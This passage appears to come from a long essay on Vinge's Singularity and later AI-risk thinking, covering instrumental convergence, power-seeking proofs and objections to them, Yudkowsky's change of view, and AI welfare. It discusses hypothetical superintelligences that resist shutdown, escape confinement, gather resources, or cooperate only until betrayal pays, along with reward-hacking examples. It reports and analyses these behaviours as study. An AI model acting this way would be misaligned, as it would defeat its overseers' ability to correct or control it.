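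Both versions concern which minds are possible and don't show which ones people are likely to build. A developer might find it easy or hard to produce a kind superintelligence, and the thesis would be true either way. It shows only that people can't infer kindness from intelligence. Bostrom thought they might still predict what a superintelligence would do from three other kinds of evidence:

- **Design.** If the builders can reliably give the machine a particular goal, people who know that goal can expect the machine to pursue it.
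- **Inheritance.** If the machine is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may keep the motives of the person it came from.
- **Shared instrumental reasons.** Some things are useful for so many goals that a superintelligence will probably seek them whatever it finally wants.

Bostrom's 1998 idea that the builders' values would reveal the future depends on predicting a mind's behavior from its design, but by 2012 he was much less confident that builders could pass their values on. He thought it would probably be easier to make a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. Experiments with simple systems give some reason for this caution, because predictions based on what the designers wanted would have been wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes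 in view and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests when there were plenty of keys around.

Inheritance would be most useful for prediction if superhuman minds came from people, as in several of Vinge's routes. If someone's brain were copied, that person's friends could predict much of how the copy would behave at first. But Bostrom warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt the copy's values. Present language models contain a great deal of information about human motives, but it doesn't follow that they share those motives, just as a historian can understand a conqueror's motives without sharing them.

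Predicting from shared instrumental reasons is the most ambitious of the three approaches, because it requires no knowledge of the machine's final goal. In what he called the "instrumental convergence thesis", Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to seek self-preservation, protection of their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources afterwards so that it could keep checking the count. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence may have a reason to escape confinement whatever its final goal.

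Bostrom didn't think this made a superintelligence easy to predict. People might foresee that it would seek resources but not how it would get them, since it could think of plans nobody else had considered. He also warned against trusting good behaviour that depended on circumstances. A machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits, then destroy them once doing so would produce more.

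### Would most minds seek power?

Several philosophers have recently questioned how much anyone can predict from instrumental reasons. Thorstad argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict a catastrophe, someone would have to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

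In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give a mathematical basis for the argument that intelligent machines would seek power. They proved, roughly, that keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning value to outcomes. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, or stay on and then settle in one of two rooms. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to it, in some order. Being off is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders, so the machine should stay on in the other four. With ten rooms, staying on would be best in ten out of every eleven orders.

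Turner and colleagues took such results to mean that machines of this kind would generally resist being switched off. They also conjectured that the machines would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a place where a machine can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland contains 98 outcomes and there are still two rooms, the best outcome is in Dreamland 98 per cent of the time.

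By the same reasoning, nearly all such machines would choose to go to Dreamland. If they would, people could remove the danger by giving them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because an intelligent machine would see little difference between one sheep and the next, then counting outcomes is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Thorstad adds that training doesn't produce values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a crossing and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make most people likely to harm her.

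This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from mathematics alone. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable systems will probably learn to avoid extreme goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research, and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could identify what people would object to. It is weaker evidence of what a much more powerful system would do, because a system with quite different goals could give the same answer. Thorstad shows that those who predict a catastrophe need to say more about how developers will train these systems, though he doesn't prove that a catastrophe is unlikely.

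Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis. He considers an agent whose goals we don't know, and which always chooses whatever it expects to serve them best. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that we often can't say which of the agent's options would give it more power. For example, a mayor with a large budget and a general with a loyal army are both powerful. The budget is more useful for building a tramline and the army for seizing a palace, so without knowing what someone wants, we can't predict which position they would choose.

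Tarsney thinks the prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone with that much power would have both the budget and the army, and could use them for almost any purpose. This makes the prediction hard to test safely. Tests on weak systems would reveal little about what a system would do with a real chance of taking control, and a test that gave it such a chance could itself be a disaster. But Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because he is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals.

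### How far the comparison with chess goes

Chess makes superhuman minds look easier to predict than they are, because everyone knows a chess program's goal and the program has only a limited set of legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. A superhuman mind acting in the world would have no such set of legal moves, and its opponents might not even know that a contest had begun.

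Elo ratings also depend on the results of earlier games. The first superhuman mind would have no earlier results against people, so a forecast of 0.91 or 0.99 would be a guess. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring victory. A careful child can draw every game of noughts and crosses against any opponent, and nobody can predict the pinball's thirteenth bounce, however long they think about it. Whether a superhuman mind would get its way depends partly on how much skill can achieve in the situation. Skill could achieve a good deal for Vinge's prisoner, because its jailers wanted complicated advice and intended to follow it.

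If people don't know what a mind wants, more intelligence may make the outcome harder to predict. Suppose you are watching a strong chess player and think it equally likely that she is trying to win or trying to lose. For simplicity, assume that she is as good at losing as at winning:

| Rating lead | Expected score if trying to win | Expected score if trying to lose | Your forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
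| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Your average forecast never changes, but the two possible results move further apart as she gets stronger. Similarly, depending on its goals, a weak machine would probably do limited good or harm, while a superhuman one might bring about something close to the best or the worst outcome.

A superintelligence whose goals nobody knows needn't be as likely to help people as to endanger them. If Bostrom is right that most goals would give it reason to take resources people need, it is more likely to be dangerous than helpful. The odds are better if Thorstad is right that training tends to produce reasonable goals. Evidence that the machine was highly intelligent would not settle their disagreement, which is about its goals.

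The strong form of Vinge's claim is wrong because people already know some things that no mind can do, and can sometimes predict that a mind will reach its goal. The mild form is much harder to dispute. People probably couldn't foresee a superhuman mind's plans in any detail, and might be unable to imagine the world it made even if they knew what it valued.

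## What did later writers on AI risk keep, change and drop?

Later writers on AI risk cited Vinge mainly for the word "Singularity". They shared his belief in runaway improvement, his fear of extinction and his doubts about confinement, but usually credited these ideas to I. J. Good or to one another. Instead of treating the future as unknowable, they asked the narrower question of what goals a superhuman machine would have. Most of them dropped his worry about keeping human-like minds as servants.

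### What they cited him for

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published one of the most widely read early warnings in *Wired* in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end the human race. The article never mentions Vinge or the Singularity. His unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or merge with them.

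Joy's article does include a claim that sounds like Vinge's, that it is "impossible to guess how such machines might behave". Joy had found it in a passage that Kurzweil quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until nobody can run society without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Nobody plans this change, whereas Vinge's confined mind, which also wins its freedom by giving good advice, has to plan its escape. The change needs no sudden takeover and could take decades, so the slow transition that Vinge hoped for would not prevent it.

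Joy and Vinge also disagreed about the remedy. Vinge thought bans were futile, while Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment. He feared machines that could copy themselves because one robot, unlike a bomb, can become many. He found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive and thought that a nanotechnological shield might itself attack living things. He admitted that verifying relinquishment would require inspecting commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. His model was America's abandonment of biological weapons, but that example is less encouraging than he suggested because the Soviet Union had a secret programme.

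Yudkowsky, by contrast, was open about his debt to Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted to the extropians' list in September, Yudkowsky (1998) described reading *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories. On page 47 Vinge wrote that after a kind of singularity in human history "the world will pass beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He was therefore moved by the unknowability claim, in a book published before the 1993 essay, rather than by the essay's warnings.

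Academic writers were less enthusiastic. Bostrom cited the essay in a 2003 paper on the ethics of AI, for the hypothesis that superintelligence might emerge suddenly. In *Superintelligence* he credited Vinge with starting to popularise the Singularity, but he avoided the word because it had acquired "almost millenarian" overtones. An endnote links his term "speed superintelligence" to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Chalmers, in 2010, credited Vinge with introducing the term "singularity" and took the argument for a runaway increase in intelligence from Good.

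Yudkowsky's own institute did much the same. In a 2010 paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues attribute the idea of a runaway to Good and cite Vinge and Kurzweil for the later name. The institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also begins with Good. The institute was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

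By 2025, "singularity" was familiar enough to use without citing a source. That year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay titled "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and did not mention Vinge.

| Work | Year | What it credits to Vinge | What became of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, list post | 1998 | A future beyond human understanding | He later narrowed it to Vingean uncertainty |
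| Joy | 2000 | Nothing | Joy reached similar fears through Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec |
| Bostrom, ethics paper | 2003 | The sudden arrival of superintelligence | Writers now discuss it as the speed of takeoff |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues | 2010 | The name | MIRI came to prefer "intelligence explosion" |
| Chalmers | 2010 | The name and its spread | Philosophers debated Good's argument |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | The idea's popularity, and weak superhumanity | "Superintelligence" became the usual word |
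| Altman | 2025 | Nothing | The name became common property |

Citing Vinge for a word is weak evidence of his influence, because an author may look up a term's origin after settling the argument. The lack of a citation is also weak evidence that he had no influence. *Wired* had interviewed Vinge five years before it published Joy's article, and Joy discussed his fears over dinner with Danny Hillis, a founder of the company whose workshop Vinge had cited. Joy could easily have heard of the Singularity, but nothing in his article shows that he took anything from Vinge. Vinge's best-documented influence is on Yudkowsky, whose work then shaped much of what others wrote about AI risk.

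### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky at first expected the Singularity to go well because he thought intelligence led to goodness. In a series of posts in September 2008, he described how he had lost that belief.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that he began by assuming that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality". He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and he pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma would be hard to explain to a chimpanzee. Both points suggest that understanding morality takes intelligence, but they don't show that an intelligent mind will be moral.

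In 1997 he turned the assumption into an argument, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can't affect what anyone should do. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it, but a superintelligence could, so building one is right if anything is.

The argument depends largely on giving every outcome a value of zero if life has no meaning. Suppose there is an even chance that life has a meaning, and that a superintelligence which found it would do 100 units of good. The average is then 50, whatever the machine does in the other case. But people would still rather not die in a meaningless universe. If their deaths count as −1,000 in that case, the average falls to −450. Yudkowsky later noticed that the argument would work equally well if every outcome in a meaningless universe were worth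 100. He had also assumed that whatever would compel any mind to act must be what people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000. As he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that people might want certain things from an AI, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless". One of these people was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky did not want to take Atkins's money under false pretences or have a conflict over the project, so he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine. He wasn't yet frightened. He came to think that his reasons hardly mattered, because he had to consider the details for the first time to do the work.

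By June 2001 Yudkowsky had a design, which he described in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He ruled out any solution that depended on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. This agrees with Vinge's view that confinement would fail, but Yudkowsky went further by requiring a design that would work without it.

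He had still not admitted that his earlier view was wrong. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he described the new work as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky took the decisive step in 2002, while trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. When he compared this effect with evolution and human intelligence, he saw all three as processes that push the future "into a narrow region of the possible". A machine that does this needs a model of what each action will lead to and a way of ranking the results. The two are separate, so improving the model does not make the machine favor results that are better for people. Ten years later, Bostrom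 called much the same idea the "orthogonality thesis".

He then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* places Yudkowsky's change of mind in late 2002, when he gave up his plan to start coding an AI and admitted that he did not know how to build one safely. Until then he had also used a version of Vinge's argument about competition, that a project that slowed down for safety would lose to one that didn't. He now realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", and that even the most careful team in the world could build a machine that killed everyone.

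Yudkowsky doesn't mention Vinge in any of the six posts. He credits the change to the thought about Atkins, a reader's criticism and the unfinished story. Vinge had advised him in 1998 to be wary of any creed whose goal was presented as both good and inevitable, but nothing in the posts suggests that the advice had any effect.

Before the decisive step, Yudkowsky contrasted evolution, which has to play everything out in reality, with minds that can simulate the result first. Vinge had used the same contrast in 1993 to explain why progress would speed up. Yudkowsky may well have taken this from him too, though the comparison comes fairly naturally to anyone who thinks about both subjects.

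In another respect, the change moved Yudkowsky away from Vinge. While he believed that superhuman minds were beyond human understanding, he could leave morality to them without having to define it. In his 2008 posts, he repeatedly warned against building plans around something one does not understand.

### From an unknowable future to a question about goals

Bostrom had been thinking about machines with absurd goals since his 1998 example of park benches. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Yudkowsky had mentioned almost the same case in *Creating Friendly AI*, though he then thought such stories came mostly from imagining machines as people. Bostrom's 2003 paper added a machine that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip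 factories.

Yudkowsky (2006) supplied what Vinge's essay lacked, a reason why a superhuman mind might cause extinction. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that an AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. In 1998 he had also thought that superintelligences might take people apart, but he was sure they would be ethical even if they did. By 2006 he thought they might do so for no good reason.

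In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools, placing Vinge in the "event horizon" school, which holds that nobody can predict a world with superhuman minds, and Good in the "intelligence explosion" school, which Yudkowsky favoured. By then he had spent several years on what goal to give a superhuman machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed whatever humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. As in his 1997 argument, the machine would have to work out what was good, but it would start from human wishes, and only because its makers had designed it to. The proposal assumes that people's wishes would largely agree once they were better informed, which is uncertain.

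Researchers can study the narrower question by experiment, which they can't do with an unknowable future. They can check whether a small program pursues the goal its makers intended, and such tests have found many failures. But the narrower question leaves out much of what interested Vinge. He expected minds that merged and split, and he thought a computer network and its users might wake up together as a superhuman mind. It is hard to say what it would mean to give such a mind the right goal, or who would be responsible for doing so.

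Yudkowsky took much longer to stop believing that bans were hopeless. In 2001 he listed relinquishment as a harmful policy, and in 2008 he still doubted that governments would do anything sensible about AI. In their 2025 book, he and Soares ask governments for an international halt, which is close to what Joy had wanted 25 years earlier.

### Servants and inferiors

Vinge feared that minds of about human level would end up as components of larger ones, but this plays little part in most arguments about AI risk. If a superintelligence kills everyone, how it treats the minds inside it seems a minor matter. There is also no particular reason why the hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips would have conscious parts.

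The fear survived mainly among people who wrote about uploads. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described an economy run by copies of human minds, most of them made from a few hundred unusually productive people. Some copies would exist for only a few hours, to finish one task. Hanson expected the copies to work very hard and mostly to be content. Bostrom was gloomier. In *Superintelligence*, he warned that a machine might create vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study them, then delete them, which he called "mind crime". He also worried that competition might strip working minds down until nobody in the economy was conscious. Both men had taken part in the 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas, so some influence is likely, but Hanson was already writing about the economics of uploads in 1994.

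Recent work on AI welfare comes closer to Vinge's picture. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Chalmers, argued there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters.

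The masters in this work are human, whereas Vinge imagined superhuman ones, but the resemblance is otherwise close. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of the same model, each trained to be helpful and put to work on other people's tasks. Like the dedicated workers Vinge described, chatbots are single-minded to a degree that would be worrying in a person. Nobody knows whether chatbots feel anything, and their statements about their feelings are poor evidence because they learned to talk from people who have feelings.

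The 1993 essay also raises a problem about willing servants that Vinge either missed or did not pursue. He called it a wonderful dream to have a "willing slave" with a thousand times one's own abilities, yet he counted the dedicated minds among the bad outcomes. Both are willing, so the distinction must rest on something else. One difference is that the slave has 99.9 per cent of its time free, and so works less than a minute and a half a day, while the dedicated minds do nothing but work.

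Philosophers have since argued about whether it is wrong to build minds that want to serve. Steve Petersen, in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), defended building such robots, arguing that a robot that loves doing laundry is not wronged by being given laundry to do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagreed in 2020. They imagined a conscious probe designed to want only to fly into the Sun and die there for science. They thought anyone who builds a mind with the moral standing of a person should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to discover other values. Their view fits Vinge's horror of the dedicated minds better than Petersen's does. But it would also rule out much of what makes an artificial worker profitable, and Vinge's argument about competition suggests that many companies would ignore it.

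Later writers were less receptive to the idea that superior minds would be kind to inferior ones. Once they accepted that a mind could have almost any goal, they had little reason to expect kindness unless somebody built it in. Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation did support Good's Meta-Golden Rule, though it did not discuss Good. Vinge's friends had complained that the payoff for kindness to weaker minds was hard to state, and Bostrom's argument offers one. No civilisation can be sure that it isn't a simulation, so each has to allow that somebody above it may reward or punish its behaviour. Even a civilisation with nobody above it therefore has a reason to behave well.

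The reasoning works only if the unseen superiors are more likely to reward kindness than cruelty. Suppose a mind gives up 1 unit of value by being kind and sees a 1 per cent chance that a superior will reward it. Kindness is then worthwhile only if the reward is worth more than 100 units. But if the mind sees an equal chance of the same reward for cruelty, the two cancel out and kindness is a net loss of 1 unit. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that a machine's suspicion that it was in a simulation might help people to control it, which uses the idea of unseen superiors to confine a machine rather than to give it a reason for kindness.

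### The charge of religion

Some critics thought the whole subject was religion presented in technical terms. In 1998 the novelist Ken MacLeod had a character call the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and in 2008 the science journalist John Horgan wrote that it was a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

The critics had good reasons to compare the Singularity to a religion, since it offers immortality, godlike beings and an approaching date after which nothing will be the same. In his September 1998 post, Yudkowsky looked forward to the "Final Dawn" and wrote that his commitment would hardly change whether the chance of a bad outcome was zero or 90 per cent, which resembles faith. Joy had also noticed the religious appeal. He described Kurzweil's dream as a technological approach to eternity, and he thought that wanting it so much could lead people to accept too high a risk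 of extinction.

In June 2004, Bruce Sterling, another science-fiction writer, made an entertaining case against the Singularity in a lecture called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole". Vinge spoke in the same San Francisco series three years later, about futures without a Singularity. Sterling treated the Singularity as one more idea about the end of history, already dated, and argued that posthuman life would seem banal to the posthumans. He was probably right about that, since people get used to almost anything, but it offers little reassurance to people who expect to be dead by then.

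Sterling returned to the subject in 2013 and wrote that a Singularity had no business model and that no powerful group wanted one. Vinge had predicted that if superhuman minds never arrived, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, and Sterling thought this was happening. That was a reasonable reading of the previous twenty years, but a few months earlier a neural network from the University of Toronto had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the same approach led to the present AI industry.

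In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan put the charge of escapism to Yudkowsky, who replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Yudkowsky's reply is right if the charge is meant as an argument about what will happen. People dreamed of travelling to the heavens for thousands of years, often for religious reasons, and astronauts still reached the Moon. But the appeal of an idea is a good reason to check how its supporters came to believe it, especially when they have little direct evidence.

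Yudkowsky's reversal is some evidence against the charge, because someone who believed only for comfort would be unlikely to switch from expecting eternal life to expecting extinction. A critic could answer that religions have hells as well as heavens, and that Yudkowsky never stopped believing he was working on the most important event in history. In 2025 the science writer Adam Becker made a similar complaint about the wider movement in *More Everything Forever*, which criticises Silicon Valley's faith in technological salvation.

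The charge fits Vinge less well, because he said in 1993 what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s, because designers could no longer automate such complicated work, and nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of individual processors did stall around then, but chipmakers kept adding transistors, and AI developers learned to run thousands of chips in parallel.
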